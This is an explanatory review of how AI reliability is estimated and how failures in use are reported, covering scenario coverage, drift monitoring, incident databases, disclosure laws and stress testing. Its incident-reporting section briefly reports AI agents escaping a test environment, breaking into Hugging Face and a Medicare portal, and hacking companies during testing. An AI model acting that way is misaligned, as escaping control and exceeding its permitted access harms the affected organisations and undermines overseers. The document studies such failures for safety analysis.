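share of unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

If 40 types appear exactly once in 10,000 trips, about 0.4% of future trips will be of an unseen type. If we remove one trip from the log at random, the chance that it was the only trip of its type is 40 in 10,000. Such a trip would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The chance that the next trip is of a new type is nearly the same, because it follows 10,000 trips instead of 9,999.

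This estimate limits how much the unseen types could raise the overall failure rate. Suppose the dry city's failure rate of 0.28% covers only the situations in the log. If the cars failed on every trip of an unseen type, the overall rate would be about 0.68%. But the estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the trips into types. If the types included the exact street and minute, every trip would be unique and the estimate would be 100%.

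Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, consider when a company can stop collecting driving data. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. They add one hypothetical unseen scenario type to the known ones, give it a small probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They repeat the simulation many times and find the number of draws that completes the set in, say, 99% of runs. If the company has already collected more scenarios than that without meeting a new type, it can stop.

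In one example, a company has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. If a hypothetical type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the company needs 46,561 scenarios, so it can stop collecting. If the type makes up 1 in 100,000, the company needs 512,982 and has to continue.

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, almost all the time goes on waiting for it, and the reasoning behind the rule of three gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. The chance of missing a type with probability p falls to 1% after about 4.6/p observations, or 46,000 in this example. The two methods differ when some known types are also very rare. In a city example with fifteen such types, the simulation required 46,007 observations for a new type with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, while the rule of three gives about 3,000. The simpler calculation fits the question better because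 the simulation also required observations of the rare known types, which the company had already seen.

As with the rule of three, the observations have to be independent and resemble future use. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found on mountain roads. They invented three of their four sets of frequencies, so their examples show how the method works but not how much data real traffic requires. The people who label the data need an "other" category because they can't identify new types if they have to choose from a fixed list.

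Rare types can also add up. A thousand types that each occur once in 200,000 trips together make up 0.5% of use, but a test that only rules out new types more common than 1 in 10,000 can't exclude them. The Good–Turing estimate suits this case better because it measures their total share.

*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for simulated driving tests. Testers can stop when recent runs have added few new situations and few new failure modes, and the interval around the failure rate is narrow. A simulator that generates little variety would meet the first two conditions quickly, so testers would still need field data to check what it leaves out.

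### Profiles for image classifiers

Situations are harder to define for a classifier, because almost every image it receives is different. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with a simple case in which the inputs are points in a square and the classifier sorts them into two classes. They divide the square into 62,500 cells, each smaller than the shortest distance between points of different classes, so that every cell should have a single correct label. They estimate each cell's share of use from the density of the data, and estimate its failure rate by testing random points inside the cell.

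The weighted sum gives a failure rate of 0.49%, compared with 0.30% if every cell counts equally. The weighted rate is higher because many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

On ordinary test data, however, the classifier's error rate was 1.8%. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, the two figures should roughly agree. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers take the classifier's most common answer as correct in cells without labelled data. If the classifier is consistently wrong in such a cell, the cell counts as free of failures. Their other experiments fit this explanation. With sparse data, and so more empty cells, the test error was 8.0% and the estimate 0.83%. With dense data, the figures were 0.79% and 0.52%.

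Images make the problem far worse. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and dividing the brightness of each into two levels gives about 10^236 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph in a second data set to 16, and test only the cells with the most use. They estimate failure rates of 3.7% for digits and 23.4% for photographs, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. The estimates are higher because they include slightly altered images, which these classifiers handle badly. But nobody measured how often such alterations occur in use, and the researchers assume that all small alterations are equally likely.

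In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) choose the cells at random instead of taking the most used ones, which lets them calculate a margin of error. Each cell still surrounds an image they already have, so the margin does not cover unfamiliar kinds of image.

Training data are usually a poor source for the profile, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of each category, however common it is in use. Images from actual use would be better, and they don't need labels, so an operator could help researchers estimate a profile without paying anyone to mark the correct answers.

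### Detecting changes after release

A profile describes past use, and some changes in use affect the failure rate much more than others. In the dry city, if snow rises from 1% to 2% of trips and clear weather falls by the same amount, the overall failure rate rises from 0.28% to 0.38%. If rain replaces clear weather on five percent of trips instead, the rate rises only to 0.33%.

Small shifts take time to detect. In 500 trips, the operator would expect 5 in snow before the change and 10 after it, but 10 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time even without a change. In 5,000 trips, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. If the operator checks every day, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks but usually respond more slowly. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method according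 to how serious false alarms and delays would be.

They suggest monitoring the inputs and the system's behaviour, including how often it declines to answer and how often people override it. They also suggest repeating a fixed set of test cases. If errors on those cases increase, the cause is probably a change in the system or its tools, since the inputs have stayed the same.

Two recent methods focus on whether a shift in conditions does harm. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) tests whether a decision already in force is still close to the best one under the new conditions, and ignores shifts that don't materially affect the decision. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures how shifts observed in live use affect a model's performance, whereas earlier tests mostly used shifts that engineers had listed in advance.

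Operators can also look for individual inputs that differ from the training data, such as the unfamiliar medical scans in a study that Hong and colleagues cite. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and the system can then decline to answer or pass the case to a person. False alarms limit the detector's usefulness. Suppose 0.4% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 inputs, it would flag 36 unfamiliar ones and 498 familiar ones. The system may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly.

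The effect of a shift on an existing reliability claim depends on what has changed. If only the mix of known situations has changed, an engineer can recalculate the overall failure rate with new weights. A new type of situation needs new tests, or a cautious assumption about its failure rate until they are complete. The hardest case is a change in the correct answer. If a company changes its refund policy, customers may ask a chatbot the same questions as before, so monitoring the inputs won't reveal that the old answers are now wrong. Detecting that requires a regular supply of newly checked answers.

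Zhao wants every reliability claim to include a review date and a list of changes that would trigger an earlier review. In his example, a billing chatbot is acceptable only if the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations, so an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9% is not acceptable. If requests that were rare in the test become more common, the upper limit can rise even if the estimate stays the same, because there is less evidence about those requests. The claim can therefore lapse even if the chatbot has not become less reliable.

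## How failures in use are reported, and which go missing

Researchers outside the company that runs an AI system mostly learn of its failures from news stories, reports to regulators and whatever the company chooses to publish. These sources leave out most failures, and the ones they include are not typical.

### From a failure to a public record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, record it and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope.

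Many failures go unnoticed. If a bank's software gives unfairly low credit scores to people in certain postcodes, each applicant sees only their own refusal. Developers can overlook failures too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Developers are even less likely to see failures in models they release for anyone to run on their own computers.

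People may also notice the harm without connecting it to AI. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that most electronic health records don't mark which diagnoses and treatments AI influenced, so the record of a wrong diagnosis may not show that software was involved. Employers don't have to disclose when software screens job applicants, so a rejected applicant may not know there is anything to report.

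Whether a failure is reportable depends on how "incident" is defined. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI incident is. For example, if a self-driving car stopped just short of a child, the AI Incident Database (AIID) would count the near harm as an incident, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would call it a hazard.

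Companies often know the most about their own failures but have good reasons not to disclose them. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of a failure may become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor founded the AIID and had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared collection, but after eight years few do.

Even when companies report failures, they may be slow. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public email inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

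The losses at each step compound. Suppose a dramatic failure, such as a fatal crash, has a 90% chance of passing each of five steps, and a subtle one, such as an unfair credit score, has a 50% chance. About 59% of the dramatic failures would reach the public record, but only 3% of the subtle ones. If both kinds were equally common, the record would contain about 19 dramatic failures for every subtle one.

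### What each source records and omits

| Source | Who supplies the records | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mainly from news articles | Failures without publicity |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that collects and sorts news stories | Failures without publicity |
| US federal crash reports for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Miles driven, and crashes the company never heard about |
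| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, hospitals, doctors and patients | Number of uses, and harm that nobody linked to the device |
| Company disclosures | The company | Amount of use, and whatever the company leaves out |

**News-based databases.** In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the difference comes from how they collect and count incidents. Most AIID contributors submit an article they happened to read, and human editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. The OECD monitor takes groups of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify them. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may count a later article about the same event as a new incident.

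Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in the United States. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that human reviewers differ in how they judge incidents and their severity, and recommends regular audits of incident databases.

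The share of reports that involve harm also depends on who contributes them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 public reports of problems with AI agents and similar systems, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. In its main group of 336 records, in which a generative AI system had itself taken the action, 24% involved actual harm. But one website supplied 75 of those records, none of which involved actual harm, and without them the share rises to 31%. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 87 of 92 failures that involved no attacker, but in only 2 of 199 weaknesses that researchers had reported responsibly. The overall share therefore reflects how many security researchers publish their findings more than how dangerous it is to use an agent.

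Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. These reports don't depend on press coverage, but a company can report only the crashes it learns of. A car that automatically transmits crash data can therefore appear to crash more often than one that doesn't.

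Federal crash data on self-driving cars don't include mileage, so IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. California requires companies to report collisions, disengagements and autonomous miles for their test vehicles. Santoro considers self-driving cars the one field of AI where missing exposure data is largely not a problem, which is wrong for the federal data but closer to true for California's test vehicles.

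Researchers can also use the California reports to check how well news coverage tracks actual crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving incidents from the AIID, covering July 2014 to February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and more than half of the months had no incidents. The paper used the incidents to judge when problems were rare, spreading or under control, and compared the result with California's mandatory reports. The agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Self-driving cars attract a lot of press attention, so news-based records may be even less reliable for other kinds of AI.

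The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), which examined 14 years of FDA data, treats these reports as an incomplete count. It describes work on estimating the true number of events from the probability that someone reports an event. The estimate depends heavily on that probability. For example, thirty reports would imply 150 events if hospitals report one in five, and 600 if they report one in twenty.

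Hospitals would need to agree on what to divide by to turn even a complete count of failures into a rate. Santoro suggests dividing by the number of software outputs, the number of recommendations that a clinician responds to, or the number of patient encounters in which the software is active. Suppose a hospital's software makes 20 harmful errors in a year. If it produces a million outputs that year, including 100,000 recommendations that clinicians respond to, over 20,000 encounters, the failure rate is 1 in 50,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 recommendations or 1 in 1,000 encounters. Counting recommendations would usually be the most informative, because many outputs never affect anyone's care. Hospitals could count them if health records marked which decisions AI had informed.

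**Company disclosures.** A company can give details of its failures that no outsider could obtain. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and allowed an outside investigation. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

These cases show what agents can do wrong, but the total can't be compared with another developer's, because OpenAI's agents may have carried out many more tasks or OpenAI may have searched its logs more thoroughly. A developer that has published no cases may not have looked for any.

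### Known incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how often known AI failures appear in these companies' filings. They matched 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident.

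Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings as identifiable events. For another 3, the filings mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278, the researchers found only general warnings about a similar technology or a similar harm, and fewer than a third of those warnings matched both. The incidents that companies disclosed tended to have legal consequences or large costs, such as about $304 million for the property company Zillow and $478 million for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary.

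To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents that seemed undisclosed, and found no disclosure they had overlooked. Only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with general warnings, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the search could still have missed disclosures for up to about 14% of that group. Even if it missed that many, companies would have disclosed only about 15% of the 307 incidents. The study does not show that any company broke the law, because investors may not have needed to know about most of these failures.

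*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison, which combined the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, covering 9,001 incidents. The researchers could find company filings from before and after the event for 1,901 of these incidents, and the companies had reported only 33 of them. Another 6,771 incidents involved no company that files with the US securities regulator. OpenAI does not file, yet the researchers linked it to more incidents than any filing company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

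Companies have become better at warning about types of failure in their filings. In 2016–19, 61% of incidents in which a system made an error, broke down or was open to attack were of a type the company had never mentioned. By 2024–26, that share had fallen to 19%. Investors can now learn from filings that a company's chatbot might give false answers, but companies rarely disclose there that it has done so.

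### Why a count is not a failure rate

Hong and colleagues classified 126 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand in 2021. Of the 72 reliability failures they found, 29 (40%) involved death or injury. That share can't be applied to AI failures in general, because newspapers report fatal crashes but ignore minor errors such as a wrong turn. The classification is useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur and in which kinds of system.

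The database has grown quickly since then. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that its incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, more than it held in total when Hong and colleagues examined it.

This growth does not show that AI has become less reliable, because the number of reported failures depends on three things:

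reported failures = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose that over a year, use of a system doubles, its failure rate halves, and growing press interest raises the share of failures reported from 1% to 3%. The number of reports will triple even though the system has become twice as reliable.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. Matching incidents in the AIID rose from 2 to 12, so someone looking only at that database might have concluded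 that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

The estimate is rough because it relies mainly on figures from OpenAI, which the researchers extended to all chatbots. OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations it considered challenging, so the true shares were probably lower in both years. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 59% that use had grown while the failure rate fell. If chatbot companies published the number of such conversations and graded a random sample of the responses, researchers would not have to extrapolate from OpenAI's figures.

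### Estimating missed failures from two lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in the next.

Suppose one list contains n₁ failures, another contains n₂, and m failures appear on both. The second list includes a share m/n₁ of the failures on the first. If it includes the same share of all N failures, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

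N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, a regulator might know of 60 failures of delivery robots and an insurer of 40, with 12 on both lists. The insurer's list includes 12 of the regulator's 60 cases, or 20%. If the insurer's 40 cases are also 20% of all failures, there were 200 failures. Together the two lists contain 88 different failures, so 112 are missing from both.

Researchers have used this and related methods to find out how many road injuries are missing from police records. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a study in Queensland, where about two-thirds of road-crash injuries had no matching police record, and one in France, where correcting the national police count multiplied it by 3.4. According to a review it also cites, the two assumptions most likely to fail are that the lists are independent and that every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

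Neither assumption holds if both lists come from the news. If 1,000 failures occur and only 200 reach the news, one database might pick up 120 of the 200 and another 100, with 60 in both. The formula then gives 120 × 100 / 60 = 200, which is the correct number of failures in the news but leaves out the other 800, because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

Mistakes in matching can make the estimate too high. If the analyst in the robot example missed 4 of the 12 shared cases because the regulator and the insurer described them differently, m would fall to 8 and the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. Duplicate entries, like those in the OECD monitor, would also raise it.

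No published study appears to have applied capture–recapture to AI incidents. The AIID and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair to start with because they probably share many sources. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the duplicates they found across overlapping sources can't be used to determine how many events nobody disclosed.

Insurance claims and federal crash reports would suit the method better, since neither depends on press coverage. Serious crashes would still be more likely than minor ones to appear in both, so an analyst should make a separate estimate for each level of severity. Insurers would also have to record whether the automated system was driving and share enough detail to match a claim to a crash report.

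### What companies must report by law

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases |
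| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

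Some of these duties did not yet apply in late 2026. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois take effect in January 2027. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them.

The legal thresholds for reporting are high. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition in the state laws. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether the Act required a report, since the attack caused no death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The European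 Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

Most everyday failures fall outside all four rules. When a chatbot misstates a refund policy, for example, the chatbot is not a high-risk system and the error is not a catastrophe. Matias and Zhang add that New York's law applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train, so it can miss an agent that someone builds from a smaller, freely available model. They would base the rules on what the agent can do, which tools it has and where people use it.

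None of these laws requires companies to report exposure. A report in California must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model, but not the number of tasks the model carried out. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform in use, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Reports under the EU and state laws go to public authorities, which don't have to publish them.

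New laws also make trends harder to interpret. If authorities receive more reports in 2027, the new reporting duties in New York and Illinois may be the reason.

### The case for and against wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, wants companies to report near misses as well as harm, and to include failures during training, testing and internal use. Near misses happen more often than disasters and can have the same causes, so engineers could learn from them before anyone gets hurt. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours adding voluntary reports to mandatory ones so that authorities also hear of incidents the mandatory rules don't cover.

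Supporters of a national database of AI incidents often point to aviation. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the nonprofit Future Society calls for such a database, and the article notes that the US government already tracks aviation incidents and medical-device failures. NASA has long run a system for voluntary aviation safety reports, but Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, these reports cannot be used to determine how often events occur. Wider reporting of AI failures would have the same limitation unless companies also reported how much their systems were used.

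Reporting every failure individually could be a huge burden when failures are common. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or about 1.3 million people, have conversations in a given week that show signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT responded badly to 8% of them, the share that Mengesha and colleagues assume for late 2025, OpenAI would have to file about 100,000 reports a week. No regulator could investigate them all, and many would contain very private conversations. For failures this common, regular totals and a graded random sample would take less work and be more informative than individual reports.

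Other reports could reveal a security weakness before anyone has fixed it, or help people sue the company that filed the report. McGregor suggests that governments start with AI security incidents, because governments already have ways of handling such information and companies are less likely to resist. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal incident reporting.

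Wider reporting rules can also produce uninformative reports. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that after the US securities regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed to them, and the disclosures became a weaker guide to later breaches. An AI developer that fears a penalty for not reporting might likewise report every minor anomaly, and regulators would have to search through the false alarms for the serious cases. But if reporting carries legal risk, developers have an incentive to look less hard for failures. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law already encourages some companies to avoid reporting.

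Requiring companies to report how much their systems are used would add little work, because most already count requests or tool calls for billing. It would also be fairer to large companies, which have more failures to report simply because more people use their systems. Companies may consider detailed usage figures commercially sensitive, but a regulator could keep them confidential and publish only the failure rates.

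## Tests that provoke failures on purpose

Waiting for rare failures wastes most of a test. Suppose a delivery robot meets a flooded kerb on one trip in 1,000 and gets stuck at one flooded kerb in 20. Engineers would need about 500,000 ordinary trips to see it get stuck 25 times, but only about 500 if they flooded a kerb themselves. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults between AI agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them to happen in a live system.

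An accelerated test puts a system under heavier use or harder conditions than normal so that failures come sooner. Manufacturers have long tested hardware this way. AI failures are easy to produce in such tests, but it is hard to work out what they imply about normal use.

### Three kinds of acceleration

Hong and colleagues adapt three kinds of acceleration to AI: heavier use, harder inputs and harsher surroundings. They leave out a traditional fourth kind, faster ageing, because software usually doesn't age.

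**Heavier use** means running the system more often. A developer can run 1,000 copies of an agent at once and collect 1,000 hours of use every hour. This saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the number of trials required, so a claim that needs 3,000 failure-free tasks still needs all 3,000. Heavier use can also miss failures that take time to develop. A thousand one-hour runs won't show how an agent behaves after its memory has been filling up for six weeks.

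**Harder inputs** make each trial more likely to fail. Hong and colleagues give the example of testing face recognition on identical twins. Other examples are noisy images and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool the system.

**Harsher surroundings** include bad weather for a car and broken tools for an agent. Pan and colleagues also suggest giving agents corrupted memories, tools they are not allowed to use, and web pages that contain traps.

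Harder inputs and harsher conditions reduce the number of trials needed to observe failures, but they also produce a higher failure rate than normal use would. The tester then needs a way to convert the measured rate into an estimate for normal use.

### The acceleration factor

For hardware, engineers convert the result with an acceleration factor:

life in normal use = acceleration factor × life under stress

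If a part lasts 1,000 hours under stress and the factor is 20, it should last 20,000 hours in normal use. Likewise, the chance of surviving 20,000 hours of normal use equals the chance of surviving 1,000 hours under stress.

When the stress is heat, the factor comes from a law of chemistry. Zheng and colleagues give the Arrhenius model, in which the speed of a reaction depends on the absolute temperature T, the energy E that the reaction needs to get started, and a physical constant k:

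speed = A × e^(−E/kT)

Dividing the speed at the test temperature by the speed at the normal temperature gives the factor, and the unknown constant A cancels out. If a chip fails through a reaction with E = 0.7 electronvolts and normally runs at 55°C, testing it at 125°C gives a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to almost nine years of normal use.

Even here the result is sensitive to the inputs. If E were 0.6, the factor would be only 42. The heat must also speed up the same reaction that causes failures in normal use. If it melts the solder instead, the test can't be used to estimate how long the chip will last at 55°C.

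No such law connects noise in an image to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier fails on 4% of images at noise level 2 and on 16% at level 4. Two simple curves fit these results exactly. In one, the failure rate is the square of the noise level, and in the other it doubles with each extra level. At level 0.5, which might be typical of normal use, the first curve predicts a failure rate of 0.25% and the second 1.4%. Testing at level 3 would barely help, because the curves predict 9% and 8% there, and telling them apart would take several thousand images.

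The causes of failure may also differ between these tests and normal use. A classifier might miss a pedestrian under heavy noise because the outline has disappeared, but miss one in normal use because the person is pushing a bicycle. Reducing the first kind of failure would not necessarily reduce the second.

Results from adversarial attacks are even harder to convert into a real-world failure rate, because a person or program searches for the inputs that do the most damage. How often such inputs occur in use depends on how many attackers there are and what they want, which more tests of the classifier can't measure.

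Hong and colleagues consider modelling the acceleration factor the key step in predicting reliability from these tests. To model it for noise, researchers would need images from normal use, with the noise level and the classifier's errors recorded for each. They could then check which curve fits at low noise. Until then, a stress test can reveal ways a system fails, and whether it detects the problem and recovers, but it can't provide a failure rate for normal use.

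### An experiment on unbalanced training data

In two experiments on classifiers, researchers chose which stress to apply. Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, studied class imbalance, where the training data contain far more examples of some categories than of others.

Lian and colleagues' classifiers sorted pairs of genes into three categories. The categories' shares of the data must add up to 100%, so a researcher can't raise one share without lowering another. They therefore used a mixture design, a method for experiments on blends in which the proportions of the ingredients matter. They chose seven mixes, each with at least 1% of every category: three in which one category made up 98% of the data, three in which two categories made up 49.5% each, and one with equal shares.

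They tried each of the seven mixes with two algorithms and two data sets. One algorithm was a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The test data were balanced, had the same mix as the training data, or had the reverse mix. They ran every combination three times, which gave 7 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 252 observations.

The score was the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the three categories, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Lian and colleagues fitted an equation to the results that contains each share, the products of pairs of shares, and terms for the algorithm and data set. For one data set and balanced test data, their equation gives these scores:

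| Training data | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 98% category 1 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 98% category 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 98% category 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The neural network is an exception to the finding that balanced training data generally work best. It scores slightly higher when 98% of the training data come from category 3 than when all categories have equal shares. Lian and colleagues suggest that examples from category 3 are more informative than the others. A developer could not have predicted this from the size of each category.

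The test data mattered as much as the training data. The neural network trained on 98% category 3 data has a predicted score of 1.00 on test data with the same mix, 0.86 on balanced test data and 0.74 on test data with the mix reversed. A developer who split one unbalanced data set into training and test data would see only the score of 1.00.

XGBoost scored about 0.13 higher than the neural network on average, but the two models had different inputs. The neural network received a full table of values for each pair of genes, while XGBoost received only the row totals, the column totals and the sum of the diagonal. XGBoost's advantage could therefore come from its simpler inputs or from the algorithm.

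Zheng and colleagues later added the results to DR-AIR. Pan and colleagues now list class imbalance among the stresses that testers can apply to an AI system. Nobody has shown that such an experiment predicts failures in use. If an operator recorded the mix of categories and the error rate every month, researchers could compare the equation's predictions with the actual error rates when the mix changed.

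### An experiment on attack and recovery

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, studied an image classifier under repeated attack. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories, such as horses and ships. They trained the classifier, a neural network, on 50,000 of the pictures until it reached a set standard, such as 70% accuracy, and used the other 10,000 to create attacks.

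The researchers attacked the classifier with two methods. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts each pixel in that direction, all by the same amount. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps. They varied the strength of the attacks and the share that used each method.

In each of about 30 rounds, the researchers mixed altered and unaltered pictures, counted the misclassified ones, and retrained the classifier on the mixture. They recorded the accuracy and the settings for each round. A second data set records each misclassified picture's position in the sequence, which serves as a failure time.

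According to Pan and colleagues, accuracy can fall under attack and recover as the classifier retrains. A single accuracy score would not show this. The experiment measures both reliability and resilience, the ability to recover from a disruption. Faddi and colleagues also fitted reliability growth models and found that they followed the failures better when they included the attack strength, the attack mix and the learning rate (how much the classifier changes in response to each error).

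The failure counts include many ordinary mistakes, because a classifier with 70% accuracy gets about 300 of every 1,000 unaltered pictures wrong. The strongest attacks may also change a picture so much that a person couldn't recognise it either. Recovery from two known attack methods doesn't show that the classifier would resist a third, which a real attacker could try. Testing each retrained version on a method left out of its training would show how much of the improvement carries over to new methods.

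### Testing rare situations often

Importance sampling avoids the need for an acceleration factor when testers know how common a situation is in normal use. They test rare situations far more often than users meet them, then give each result a weight that restores its natural share:

weight = share of normal use / share of tests

Suppose flooded kerbs make up 0.1% of the robot's trips but half of 1,000 test trips, and the robot gets stuck on 25 of those 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.1% / 50%, or 0.002. Together, the 25 failures add 25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.005% to the failure rate in normal use. Without the weights, they would add 2.5%, which is 500 times too much.

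The other 500 trips represent 99.9% of normal use, so each has a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, 40 times as much as all 25 failures at flooded kerbs combined. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate on ordinary trips could be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. Importance sampling therefore works best when testers already know which situations cause most of the failures. If they guess wrong, the estimate can be less precise than one from ordinary testing.

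In the 2017 paper *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, Ding Zhao, Henry Lam and colleagues simulated other drivers cutting in front of an automated car. They modelled those drivers on records of real driving in Michigan, then made dangerous cut-ins more common and weighted the results to correct for this. A search program found the changes that gave the most precise estimates. The method was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving, so 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

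The speed-up applied to one kind of crash and a simulated car, and it depended on the records of real driving. If very close cut-ins were three times as common as the records suggested, the estimated rate of crashes from them would be too low by a factor of three, however many simulations the researchers ran. So field data on how often dangerous situations occur are useful even if they contain no failures of the automated car.

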